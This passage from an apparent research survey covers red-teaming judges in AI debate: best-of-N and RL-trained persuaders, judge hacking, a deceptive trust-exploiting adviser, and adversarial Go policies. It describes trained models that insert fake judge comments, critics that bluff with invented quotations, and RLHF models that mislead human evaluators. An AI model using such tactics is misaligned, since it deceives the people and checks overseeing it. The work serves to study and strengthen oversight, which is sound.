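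The calculation works backwards from the end of the debate. In the version without rebuttals, it takes the judge's scores for the 50 critiques of each solution and computes the average score if the critic picked the most damaging of m critiques. This average is the solution's value. The calculation then finds how often the proposer would pick each solution when choosing the most valuable of n. From a pool of 50, the proposer picks the solution with rank r, where 50 is the best, with probability (r/50)^n − ((r−1)/50)^n. At n = 10, the proposer picks the top solution 18% of the time. One pool of samples gives results for many combinations of n and m without further model calls.

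Arcadia Alignment used 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (programming), miniF2F (proofs in the formal language Lean) and ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with colored grids). For most of them, Sonnet 4.6's success rate was 5–60%. Arcadia mainly measured whether the selected solution was correct, because it wanted to learn what training with these rewards would produce.

Without a critic, selection led to judge hacking on the programming and Lean questions. As n grew, the judge approved more of the selected solutions, but fewer of them were correct. On the grid puzzles, however, selection with the same judge raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

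Adding a critic reduced the judge hacking on both kinds of question, lowering the judge's approval and raising accuracy. On the programming questions and grid puzzles, a rebuttal raised accuracy further, and the critic and rebuttal beat extra thinking by the proposer. On the Lean proofs, the rebuttal lowered accuracy, and the critic and rebuttal did not beat extra thinking. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a 2026 post on debates about code and logic, similarly attributes most of the benefit to the critic's first message, but rebuttals changed little in its debates.

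Choosing the most damaging critique made almost no difference compared with using an ordinary one, though the uncertainty was large and the effect varied by question. In a follow-up comment, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's scores over extra critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging one added little in most settings. An average over several critiques gives a steadier estimate of how good a solution is. For judge red-teaming, this suggests that it may be worth scoring each argument several times before generating more arguments.

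Selecting for persuasiveness can favor a critique that contains an error, as it did for one programming question. The task was to find the expected length of a random walk that must visit every point of a star-shaped network, and the proposed formula was wrong. For a center with two neighbors, the formula gives 6 steps, but the correct answer is 5: one step out, one step back, and an average of three more to reach the other neighbor. One critique also gave 6 and concluded that the formula was right for that case, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being correct. Another critique gave 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero. Selection favored the second critique because it convinced the judge, who in this case reached the correct verdict despite the critique's miscalculation.

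On another question, even the best of ten critiques contained no working counterexample, and stronger selection of critiques made the final solutions less accurate. When the model can't produce an argument that would settle the question, selection can only choose the most convincing of its inconclusive arguments.

This experiment measured judge hacking, because the proposer chose its own solutions and many were correct. Experimenters could use the same data to measure error under attack by keeping only the wrong solutions in the pool and checking how often the judge accepts the best of n.

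### Does best-of-N approximate reinforcement learning?

Debate training would use reinforcement learning, which repeatedly updates a model's weights to make successful behavior more likely. People disagree about whether best-of-N can stand in for it. In an online discussion of Khan and colleagues' paper, some readers had expected "more persuasive" to mean trained against the judge, and one doubted that the results would generalize far without such training. Dan Valentine, a co-author, replied that best-of-N is "a reasonable approximation of moderate amounts of RL training", but agreed that RL training would apply much more optimization pressure.

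Gao and colleagues' results partly support both sides. They found that reinforcement learning moved a model many more nats from its starting point than best-of-N did for the same improvement, partly because training can change a model in ways unrelated to the reward. An experimenter therefore can't match the two methods by nats. But when the researchers plotted the large model's rating against the small model's, the curves for the two methods looked more alike. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall for training methods that use no separate reward model, so the pattern doesn't depend on one method.

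Arcadia Alignment relies on this similarity. It argues that reinforcement learning moves further along much the same curve of accuracy against approval, so the direction of the trend may carry over even if the final accuracy doesn't. It cites a change in win rates of more than 20 percentage points, and the appearance of judge hacking with only ten samples, as evidence that its selection was strong enough to be informative. It claims that success under best-of-N is necessary but not sufficient for a debate protocol to work in training.

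Its main reservation is that selection treats each question separately, while a trained debater can learn a habit that fools the judge on every question. Arcadia Alignment calls this universal judge hacking. Suppose a misleading style of argument would work on any topic but appears only once in a million samples. With 1,000 samples for one question, selection will almost certainly miss it. A training run with 100 samples on each of 10,000 questions has a 63% chance of producing it at least once. If each later round of training made it ten times as likely, it would be common after about six rounds.

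Arcadia Alignment acknowledges other differences from real training. Its judge answered in one word without reasoning first. Letting the judge reason on the programming questions changed little, except in the version without a critic. The debaters couldn't reason in private, so critics sometimes raised false objections before finding a real one, which probably made the judge suspicious. The number of model calls multiplies with each extra turn, so longer debates quickly become impractical.

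Training doesn't always produce a stronger persuader, however. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) tested several versions of an 8-billion-parameter model on 835 people. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made the model more persuasive by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training it to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments added only 0.03, which was not statistically significant. In that stage, the model learned from a fixed set of examples rather than by trial and error against a judge, so the result is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

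Best-of-N seems a fair proxy for light training when the model's ordinary arguments already exploit the judge's weaknesses. It is a poor proxy for long training, which can make a very rare tactic routine.

### What selection misses

Selection can't produce arguments outside the model's range. A model trained to be honest may almost never write an outright lie, and taking 16 or even 1,000 samples will do little to change that. The sampled arguments may also miss odd weaknesses in the judge that a determined attacker would look for. Valentine expects that people who knew they were arguing before a model judge would try strange adversarial strategies, and that these might work well enough that persuasiveness would no longer track accuracy. An experimenter can widen the range by sampling from several models and prompts, or by adding tactics that human attackers have discovered, but none of this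 adds concepts that no current model has.

Plans that unfold over several turns are also hard to find. Suppose an adviser could win by conceding a minor point, using the trust this earns to introduce a false assumption, and relying on that assumption at the end. If each move appears in one reply out of 20, all three appear together in only one conversation out of 8,000. Selecting turn by turn could remove the plan, because a scorer that measures only the immediate effect would reject the concession. The scorer in the *Levers* study was trained to predict the eventual change in attitude, so it could in principle rate such moves highly, but it was trained on conversations that other models had conducted without selection. An experimenter can generate whole conversations with a model judge and pick the best, but cannot do the same with a human judge, who would remember the first conversation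 during the second.

The last gap is that human judges make errors the scorer doesn't. A scorer that detects every arithmetic error will reject an argument whose error most people would miss. When Khan and colleagues scored arguments with one model and judged them with another, the link between debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy weakened. They also had people judge two weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 with four samples and GPT-3.5 with 16. Model judges rated these 139 Elo points apart, but human judges were about equally accurate with both. Khan and colleagues take this as a sign that people and models are persuaded by different things.

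Human scorers could help fill this gap if the experimenter saved them for the final choice. For example, a surrogate judge could narrow 1,000 arguments to ten, and five people could then rate those ten. At five minutes per argument, that would take about four hours in total, compared with 83 hours for one person to rate all 1,000. The surrogate would still discard some arguments that would have worked on people, so it should pass on a varied set rather than ten versions of the one it scored highest.

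## Persuaders trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning can turn a rare winning tactic into the model's usual one. A trained persuader is therefore the closest available proxy for a future debater trained to win debates. But it tends to cost more than the other proxies, and its failures are harder to interpret.

### The training loop

Training an attacker means repeating five steps:

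1. The experimenter picks a question with a known answer and assigns the persuader a wrong answer.
2. The persuader writes several arguments for it.
3. A judge scores each argument, for example by the probability it gives to the wrong answer after reading it.
4. The training algorithm compares each score with the average for that question.
5. The algorithm adjusts the persuader's weights so that arguments with above-average scores become more likely and the rest become less likely.

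Suppose four arguments score 20%, 30%, 30% and 60%. Their average is 35%, so the update makes arguments like the last one more likely and arguments like the other three less likely. If all four had scored 30%, the persuader would have learned nothing, because the update depends only on differences between scores. The judge's own weights usually stay fixed. After training, the experimenter measures error under attack on new questions, since the persuader may have learned tricks that work only on the training questions.

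The experimenter should reward an attacker only when the judge accepts a wrong answer, because training can override an instruction to mislead. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, researchers prompted some models to give wrong answers to mathematics problems but rewarded them for the judge's approval. The models gradually abandoned the instruction and solved the problems correctly, presumably because the judge was easier to convince with correct solutions.

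### Surrogate judges and human judges

Training on human verdicts would take even longer than using them to select arguments. With 2,000 questions, four arguments per question and two passes through the questions, a run needs 16,000 verdicts, or more than 1,300 hours of judging at five minutes each. Most experimenters therefore train against a surrogate judge, and the persuader learns to exploit the surrogate's weaknesses whether or not people share them.

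An off-the-shelf model may be a poor surrogate for a human judge. Arnesen and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo agreed with the adviser in 72% of consultancies, though the adviser was right only half the time and had not yet been trained to persuade. The model's stated probabilities were also overconfident. Fine-tuning it on human verdicts from two earlier experiments made it more accurate and better calibrated, meaning its confidence came closer to how often it was right.

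Fine-tuning of this kind brings the surrogate's judgments closer to people's on arguments like those the people read. The surrogate matters most for arguments that appear only after training, but fine-tuning can't do the same for those because nobody has judged any of them yet.

Models and people make different mistakes partly because they read differently. A model judge standing in for a person receives the whole debate as one stream of text, so a passage that imitates the format of a verdict can influence it, while a person would probably find the passage odd. A person may skim the fourth page or resist a conclusion that reflects badly on a friend, and the model judge may do neither. Errors that only the model judge makes inflate the persuader's training score, and the persuader has no reason to learn to exploit errors that only people make, because it is never rewarded for doing so.

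The choice of judge matters even among models. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 tried to change how strongly three smaller models agreed with a claim, measured on a seven-point scale. After three rounds, the average shift was 1.06 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 1.27 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.81 for Mistral-7B.

Cheng and You also had 45 people review transcripts of conversations with their simulated listener, and report that its changes of opinion were reasonable in direction and size. Such a review is useful for catching a surrogate that behaves absurdly. But people can find someone else's reaction reasonable without being persuaded themselves, so the review doesn't establish that the same arguments would have changed the reviewers' minds.

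To measure how well the persuader's training transfers to people, an experimenter can save copies of the persuader before, during and after training. Each copy then argues for the same wrong answers to new human judges. If the surrogate's error rate under attack rises from 20% to 60% over training and the human judges' rises from 20% to 30%, about a quarter of the persuader's gain transferred to people. The intermediate copies matter because over-optimizing against the surrogate can eventually make arguments less persuasive to people.

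This takes far less human judging than training on human verdicts. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% requires about 290 independent verdicts per copy, or roughly 24 hours of judging at five minutes each. A second surrogate not used in training can provide a quick preliminary check. But agreement between two surrogates is weak evidence of how people would judge, since models often share training data and tendencies.

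If little of the persuader's success against the surrogate transfers to human judges, the experimenter can collect human verdicts on the trained persuader's arguments, fine-tune the surrogate on them, and resume training. Each round reduces the differences between the surrogate and human judges that the persuader has already exploited. It does less to teach the surrogate errors that only people make, because the persuader may never have written the arguments that would reveal them.

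### Early training runs

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes experiments in which debaters were trained against a model judge. The debaters, fine-tuned versions of Claude 2, argued about QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each wrote one argument without seeing its opponent's. The reward was the difference between the judge's logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) for the two answers. In some runs, Anthropic also trained the judge to predict the correct answer from the arguments.

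The debaters' Elo ratings generally rose with training, and best-of-N selection raised them further. The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% during training. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but saw no arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had learned something about evaluating arguments.

When both debaters were equally strong, the judge's accuracy was not strongly related to their skill. When one was stronger, accuracy depended heavily on whether the stronger one was honest. The trained judge was less affected by the difference in skill but still clearly vulnerable. In self-play, a model debates a copy of itself, so the liar always faces an equally strong opponent. An experimenter who red-teams a judge by measuring only self-play accuracy can therefore miss how badly the judge does when the liar is stronger.

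Arnesen and colleagues trained a smaller model, Llama-3-8B, on earlier debate transcripts and then on its own speeches. For each position, the model learned to prefer the speech that left the surrogate more confident in its answer at the end of the debate. Debate training raised the surrogate's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The same surrogate had supplied the training reward, so the gain doesn't show how people would have judged these debates.

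They also showed the judge a separate case for each answer, written by advisers who never saw each other's arguments. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. Debate's advantage in that experiment therefore came much more from letting the judge compare two cases than from rebuttals. An attacker that does badly in debate may be losing because its case compares poorly with its opponent's, and then training it to answer rebuttals won't help much.

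In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes per answer to decide whether language models' answers were correct, and compared the results from before and after RLHF training. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way to train chatbots to give responses that people prefer. The researchers did not instruct the models to deceive anyone.

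Training made the models more convincing to people but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on QuALITY questions and 18 points on programming problems. The evaluators' time limits probably made them easier to fool, and the models chose their own answers, so these figures don't exactly measure error under attack. They are still some of the most direct evidence that ordinary training can make people's judgments worse. Arnesen and colleagues therefore treat consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human feedback.

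### Long training against a fixed judge

Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* in August 2026. The model in training was comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge read each solution to a competition-style mathematics problem and voted eight times on whether its final answer was correct. The reward for the model in training was the share of favorable votes.

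Without a critic, the solver learned to hack the judge. It used authoritative language, skipped steps, declared problems flawed, and added comments written as if by the judge or a critic. These fake comments appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The judge's weights were fixed, so this decline came entirely from changes in its input.

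The researchers' summary, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, reports that this happened in every setup they tried with a single model. They suspect that strong optimization against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find flaws unless something prevents it. Their runs support this for model judges, but it remains a conjecture for people because nobody has collected enough human verdicts to train nearly as hard against human judges.

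Adding a critic kept the judge's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones stable for much longer. The critic was the same model in a second role, arguing that the solution was wrong and earning whatever share of the votes the solver lost. Late in training, the solver still relied on shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it no longer used the other tricks.

The solver's best accuracy was 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. A model trained on the correct answers instead of the judge's verdicts reached 77.3%, so adding a critic gave about 45% of the improvement that training on the correct answers did. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but without a critic, accuracy fell after the peak as training continued, and someone training on a task with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop.

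However, the critic also hacked the judge, using bold type and capital letters and insisting that the solution contained a catastrophic flaw. The researchers also tested a weaker judge, which could not reason before answering and had to reply in fewer than fifty words. Against this judge, the critic mostly bluffed, often by inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply improved the judge's performance, although the solver also used capitals and accusations.

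The researchers think that, with current models and protocols, judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless rules restrict the debaters. Their main rule was a limit of 50 to 150 words per critique. The limit worked, but they acknowledge that it can prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error properly.

The study describes less successful concurrent work by Wells and colleagues, in which debate training made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms and judge hacking got worse. DeepMind used harder problems and more capable models, but nobody has varied these factors one at a time. Because such runs are expensive, Arcadia Alignment proposes in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* screening protocols with best-of-N before training.

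These runs show that training can find serious weaknesses in a model judge without anyone describing them to the attacker. They are much weaker evidence about human judges. Most people would presumably notice a mathematical solution written to look like the judge's verdict, although emphatic language and invented quotations might persuade them.

### Choosing the reward, opponent and budget

A training run can produce a weak attacker if the surrogate is poorly chosen, but small differences in the form of the reward can also change the result. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded debaters with the judge's confidence in their answer. Debaters rewarded instead with the logarithm of that confidence won only 41% of debates against them, and those rewarded with its log-odds won 42%.

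The final verdict in a long conversation is a poor guide to which of the persuader's moves worked. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this problem for a persuader with 4 billion parameters in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*. The listener was a larger model playing a character with hidden reasons for resisting, such as a strong prior belief or a dislike of pressure. After each turn, the researchers asked the listener three yes-or-no questions outside the conversation, including whether it was becoming more open to the proposal. They rewarded the persuader when the probability of "yes" rose.

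The turn-by-turn reward, combined with a reward for the final decision, raised the share of listeners who fully accepted the proposal from 35.8% to 52.5%. Doubling the weight on the turn-by-turn reward lowered acceptance to 30.0%, even though listeners became just as receptive. An attacker rewarded for sounding clear or trustworthy could likewise impress the judge without changing the verdict.

The choice of opponent affects what the attacker learns. An attacker that trains without an opponent learns what the judge will accept but gets no practice in surviving a rebuttal. A fixed opponent provides that practice, but the attacker may learn to exploit the opponent's habits. For example, if the opponent always overlooks unit errors, the attacker can win by making them, but this would fail against anyone who checks units.

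An opponent that trains at the same time is harder to exploit in this way, but the attacker's win rate can then stay flat while both sides improve. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* detects this hidden progress by matching saved versions of the solver and critic from throughout training against opponents from slightly earlier and later. The solver seemed to improve for about the first 40% of training, and the critic for about the first 25%.

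Too little training can also hide an attack. When the researchers told a solver to give wrong answers, it spent roughly the first 20% of training learning to ignore the instruction, and only then began to hack the judge. If training had stopped before then, the judge would have looked safe. Longer training, however, may give the attacker time to specialize in errors that only the surrogate makes. Saving copies of the attacker at regular intervals lets the experimenter test people on whichever version is most dangerous to them.

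### Small trained models and larger untrained ones

Experimenters often can't train the strongest models, because the companies that own them don't release the weights. They may have to choose between training a small open model and prompting a much larger one. The evidence is mixed on which makes the better attacker.

In the experiment by Liu, Shen and colleagues, the small trained model gained full acceptance in 52.5% of 120 new scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best of five untrained models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The lead is smaller, at 73.3% to 61.6%, if the count includes listeners who agreed on condition that one remaining detail checked out. The trained model also beat the untrained persuaders when the researchers replaced the listener with models it hadn't trained against, so it hadn't learned only the original listener's quirks.

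Cheng and You found the reverse. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, and its average effect over three rounds rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points on the seven-point scale. This was still much smaller than the effect of larger models without any training in persuasion. DeepSeek-R1 shifted the same listener by 1.27 points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 1.04.

Several differences could explain the disagreement. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a flagship model might have beaten the trained one in the first experiment too. The reward may matter even more than model size. When Liu, Shen and colleagues rewarded only the final decision, their persuader reached 24.2%, about the same as Haiku. Cheng and You also rewarded only the listener's resulting position. A more informative reward might have narrowed the gap in their experiment, though their model may also have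 been too small to do much better.

A trained model is therefore not necessarily the stronger attacker, and an experimenter should compare it with the best available prompted model on the same judge. If the prompted model does better, the small model's training score is weak evidence of what a superhuman persuader could do. Neither experiment used human listeners, and both measured whether listeners accepted a position or proposal, which is not necessarily an error.

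### Attackers fitted to human behavior

An experimenter can fit the surrogate to records of people's behavior instead of using a general-purpose model. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained one neural network to imitate people's choices in simple laboratory tasks, and a second to steer the first towards a chosen pattern of behavior. The second network then interacted with people and shifted their choices in the intended direction in experiments on choosing between options, withholding a response, and exchanging money with a partner.

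*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to an AI adviser. Twenty-five teams of three students answered 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After each question, team members discussed their answers and divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how much they trusted each one's answer. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and then learned the correct answer.

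For the first ten questions, the assistant was honest and right 75% of the time. For the other fifteen, it tried to lower the team's score. It had to decide when to lie, since a lie might lose the team points immediately but would also reduce the team's trust in its later answers. When it lied, it backed the answer of the team member with the best record, if that answer was wrong.

The researchers compared two ways of predicting trust. The cognitive model came from psychological research and treated trust as a summary of past successes and failures. In a simple version with equal weights, an assistant that has been right s times and wrong f times has an expected trust of (1 + s)/(2 + s + f), so eight successes and two failures give 0.75. The learned model, a small neural network, predicted trust from the round number, who was right in the current round, and recent performance. The learned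 model predicted the teams' behavior more accurately than the cognitive model.

Attacks that used the learned model also lowered scores significantly more than attacks that used the cognitive model (p < 0.05). They lowered scores significantly compared with the honest rounds (p < 0.01), while the cognitive-model attack on its own had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.12).

This suggests that fitting an attacker to people's behavior makes it more dangerous, but the comparison covers only 13 teams against 12. The two attackers also had different rewards and planned different distances ahead, so better predictions may not explain the whole difference. Teams learned the right answer after every question, which helped the learned model predict their trust, but a judge in a real debate may never learn it.

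Musaffar and colleagues tested how influence builds up over time, which most experiments with judges exclude. Teams learned to distrust the assistant, but only after it had made them lose points. The assistant influenced teams only by choosing when to be wrong, without writing anything persuasive. For debate, an experimenter could fit a similar model to a judge's past verdicts and use it to decide when a dishonest adviser should lie.

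### What training adds and what it leaves out

Training can produce strategies that span several turns. The persuader in the experiment by Liu, Shen and colleagues opened with questions about the listener's concerns in about 80% of conversations. It then offered detailed plans and asked for a commitment. Nobody had instructed it to follow this order, and the same model before training offered far fewer concrete plans. But Haiku 4.5 showed a similar pattern without being trained for the task, so a more capable model may not need training to adopt it.

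In training, persuaders also learn exploits that work on many questions, which is the universal judge hacking that Arcadia Alignment warned about. In DeepMind's experiment, impersonation spread to almost every solution because it worked regardless of the problem's topic. General exploits matter most for the safety of debate because a debater can use them on questions whose answers nobody knows.

Training a persuader against a surrogate for the human judge doesn't teach it to exploit errors that only people make, and rewarding it for persuasion teaches it little about the subject. A model that knows little metallurgy may learn to sound confident about steel, but it won't know which false claims would fool a metallurgist. A persuader trained this way is an even worse proxy for a system that argues from concepts no person has.

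### When training finds no attack

If a training run fails to raise error under attack, the judge may be hard to fool, or the persuader may never have tried the arguments that would have worked, which is called an exploration failure. These explanations are hard to tell apart because the algorithm can reinforce only what the persuader happens to write.

The problem is worst for judges that already seem reliable. Suppose each argument either wins or loses, and the persuader writes four per question. If each has a 20% chance of winning, about 59% of questions produce a mixture of wins and losses, so the persuader learns something from them. If each has a 1% chance, only about 4% do, and the persuader learns nothing from the rest, even if some argument it has never tried would win every time. Similarly, when Liu, Shen and colleagues rewarded only outcomes, a growing share of their groups of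 four conversations ended identically and contributed nothing to training.

A run may also fail because the feedback is too noisy or too weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a critic trained on the correct answers learned to classify solutions accurately. When the reward depended instead on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. The researchers blame a stubborn judge or noisy feedback. The critic could recognize the truth, so its slow progress in persuading the judge was a poor measure of what it knew.

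Several methods can make exploration failure less likely. The judge can score arguments by probability, so that a near miss gets a higher reward than a hopeless attempt. The persuader can start with tactics that human attackers have discovered, or train against an easily fooled judge before moving to a harder one. Repeating the run with different rewards and starting models also helps, since a failure that occurs under only one setting probably has little to do with the judge. These methods would not reveal an attack that every version of the persuader misses. Superhuman Go programs, for example, had beaten strong opponents for years before researchers trained adversaries specifically to exploit them.

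An experimenter can measure how well a training setup finds weaknesses by planting one. For example, a copy of the surrogate could be modified to accept any argument that mentions a particular city. If the untrained persuader mentions that city once in 1,000 arguments, and training soon makes it do so every time, the setup can find weaknesses about that rare. If training misses a city that appears once in 100,000 arguments, a failed run against the real judge is weak evidence that the judge has no equally rare weakness. Real weaknesses may be harder to find than a single word, so even success on the planted one may overestimate what the training would catch.

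## Checking whether a proxy predicts a stronger attacker

A test with any of these proxies measures the judge's error rate against an attacker that exists today. Researchers can check in three ways how well that rate predicts the error rate against a stronger attacker. They can study a problem so small that a computer can work out the strongest possible attack. They can look at whether general skill predicted success against a particular opponent in the past. And they can use results from a series of weak attackers to forecast the result for a stronger one, then run the stronger one to check the forecast.

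### A judge small enough to attack perfectly

*Quantilized Debate and Consultancy in Image Environments* (2026) builds on the 2018 demonstration in which debaters revealed pixels to an image classifier. Each image is divided into 36 cells, and the judge sees four of them. There are only 58,905 ways to choose four cells, so a computer can try them all.

The judge is a small neural network trained to sort images into ten categories from four random cells of each. In consultancy, an agent that sees the whole image names a category and reveals four cells to support it. In debate, the agent names a category, then takes turns revealing cells with an opponent that tries to lower the judge's confidence in that category. Both play exact minimax, in which a computer works backwards from every possible ending and assumes that each side always makes its best move.

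To produce weaker agents, the researchers used quantilizers, which rank their options and pick one at random from the top k. The value of k limits how hard the agent can optimize. With k = 1 it always takes the best option, and when k covers every option it picks at random. If a consultant chooses from the top 589 sets of cells, or 1% of them, each of those sets is 100 times as likely to appear as it would be by chance.

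Only the choice of cells is random. The agent always names the category with the highest average score over the cells it might reveal. The weakest agent therefore names the category that the judge scores highest on average across all 58,905 sets. This answer is usually far more accurate than the judge's prediction from any single set.

The images were handwritten digits, clothing and photographs. The researchers also made a "whitened" version of each dataset, which lacks the simplest statistical differences between categories. The table shows how often the agent names the right category and how often the judge picks the right category from the cells it sees. These two accuracies are equal for the strongest consultant. The judge was frozen, meaning its weights stayed fixed throughout.

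| Images | Weakest agent right | Strongest consultant right | Strongest agent in 4-turn debate right | Judge right, random cells | Judge right, best point in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 60.6% | 90.4% |
| Digits, whitened | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 58.0% | 79.5% |
| Clothing | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Clothing, whitened | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 55.6% | 63.2% |
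| Photographs | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 39.3% | 44.4% |
| Photographs, whitened | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 35.9% |

### What a half-strength agent would have predicted

The consultant's accuracy fell almost steadily as it became stronger, so a test at half strength would have correctly predicted the direction of the change at full strength. The total fall ranged from 3.1 points on the original digits to 22.8 on the whitened ones. Debate accuracy stayed roughly flat, ending between 4.0 points lower and 1.8 points higher with the full-strength agent than with the weakest. The size of the consultant's fall is harder to predict, because it differed sevenfold across the six datasets and a result on one would have been a poor guide to another.

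Someone who tested only up to a half-strength consultant would have wrongly concluded that stronger consultants help the judge. On five of the six datasets, the judge's accuracy rose as the consultant grew stronger and fell only after the consultant was 78–95% of the way to full strength. On whitened clothing, accuracy rose from 55.6% to 63.2% and then fell to 50.6%.

The curve rises at first because a moderately strong consultant usually names the right category, so choosing cells more carefully gives the judge better evidence for a true answer. Near full strength, the consultant finds rare sets of cells that make the judge confident of a false answer. The curve would probably not rise at first for an attacker assigned a wrong answer, since better support for that answer should only mislead the judge more.

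The experiment gives a minimum for error under attack, even though it didn't assign wrong answers. The strongest consultant picks whatever category and cells make the judge most confident, and on whitened clothing 49.4% of the categories it picked were wrong. An attacker free to argue for any wrong category could therefore fool this judge on at least 49.4% of the images.

Debate's flat curve is less encouraging than it looks. At every strength tested, debate between equally strong players was at most 2.9 points more accurate than the weakest agent, which needs no opponent and only averages the judge's opinions. The researchers suggest that the opponent mostly keeps the agent away from the rare cells that fool the judge. They also note that averaging works here because random cells are informative, whereas random lines from a book would rarely help answer a question about it.

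The weaker agents are also an odd model of weak persuaders. A quantilizer moves partly at random but predicts the rest of the game perfectly, whereas people usually make bad moves because they can't see what will follow.

### What changed when the judge was trained

The researchers then trained judges on the cells that the agents selected. At each step, the agents chose their best play from 1,296 samples, and the training algorithm adjusted the judge's weights towards the right answer. In the version closest to real oversight, the judge also saw which category the agent had named.

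Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared. On the original digits, the agent named the right category 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 93.4–94.1% in two-turn debate, depending on the scoring rule. On whitened clothing, the figures were 75.5% and 75.4–76.2%. Four-turn debate did worse on both. The judge had learned to accept the agent's claim most of the time, but it scored false claims low often enough that the agent usually did best by naming the right category.

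More search also seemed to start helping. In a further run on whitened clothing, the consultant was right 76.6% of the time when it searched 1,296 sets of cells and 73.6% when it searched 324. Each figure comes from one judge trained at that level of search, so the difference is only suggestive, but the results with the frozen judge went the other way.

However, the trained judges faced a weaker attack. The 1,296 possibilities cover only about 2.2% of the sets of cells, whereas the strongest consultant searched every set against the frozen judge. The networks also differed in design. An exhaustive search might still find serious weaknesses in a trained judge.

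A measurement on one judge may therefore poorly predict how that judge will perform after more training. This matters for human judges, who fall between frozen and fully trainable ones. They learn from experience, but nobody can correct them after each of thousands of attacks, and many of the questions they will judge have no known correct answer.

Results under one scoring rule show why experimenters should report both the agent's accuracy and the judge's. Under this rule, the opponent also had to name a category and could name the same one as the agent. The two often agreed, and then neither had any reason to reveal useful cells. When the judge couldn't see the claim, the agent was right on 88–94% of the digits, but the judge was right on only about 58%.

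### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

The image experiment varied one kind of strength, but real attackers differ in many ways, and the most skilled one may not be the most dangerous to a particular judge. The clearest evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained programs, called adversaries, to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversaries played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its neural network about any position, but could not read its weights.

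The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, that is, without looking ahead before moving. It tricked KataGo into passing when the scoring rules gave the adversary the win. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that prevented such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. But a second adversary, trained against the patched version, learned to exploit a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures it. This adversary was trained with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 95.7% of 1,052 games against a patched KataGo that searched enough to be much stronger than the best human players.

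Amateurs beat both adversaries, and even novices could beat the second. A rating system can't represent this pattern. The second adversary won 97% of its games against unpatched KataGo, which implies a lead of about 600 Elo points. KataGo is stronger than professionals, who are far stronger than novices, so the ratings would predict that the adversary almost never loses to a novice.

Go programs usually improve when they search more positions per move, but the second adversary got no better beyond 600 positions and may have got worse. KataGo's estimates of its chance of winning gave little warning of a loss. They were typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

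Weaknesses also changed as KataGo improved. An attack that beat the latest version worked well against a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against a much earlier one. Attacks developed against that early version failed against both later ones. If judges behave similarly, red-teaming a weak judge could find errors that a better judge doesn't make and miss errors that the better judge does make.

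### Attempts to fix the Go programs

Giving KataGo more time to search made it harder to beat but didn't remove the weakness. The adversary won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 games when it searched ten million, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

KataGo's developers instead trained the program to resist the ring attack. From December 2022, they started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a version using only modest search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, using about half the computing power of its original training. It won 47% of 400 games against the defended program, at a search level where it had won more than 95% before the defensive training. It still captured rings,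 but in a slightly different way.

The defense did make attacks take more resources, and the researchers think that much more of this training might make KataGo impractical to exploit. But the fixed attacker's 50 losses showed only that KataGo could resist that attacker. An experimenter who trains judges to spot the arguments that fooled them should likewise let the attacker adapt before concluding that the judges have improved.

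These results suggest that experimenters shouldn't choose attackers only by Elo rating or general ability. A debater that loses to every other debater might still have one trick that works on a particular judge. Experimenters should therefore reward some attackers only for fooling the judge under test, even if those attackers argue poorly by any other standard.

### How far the analogy with Go extends to human judges

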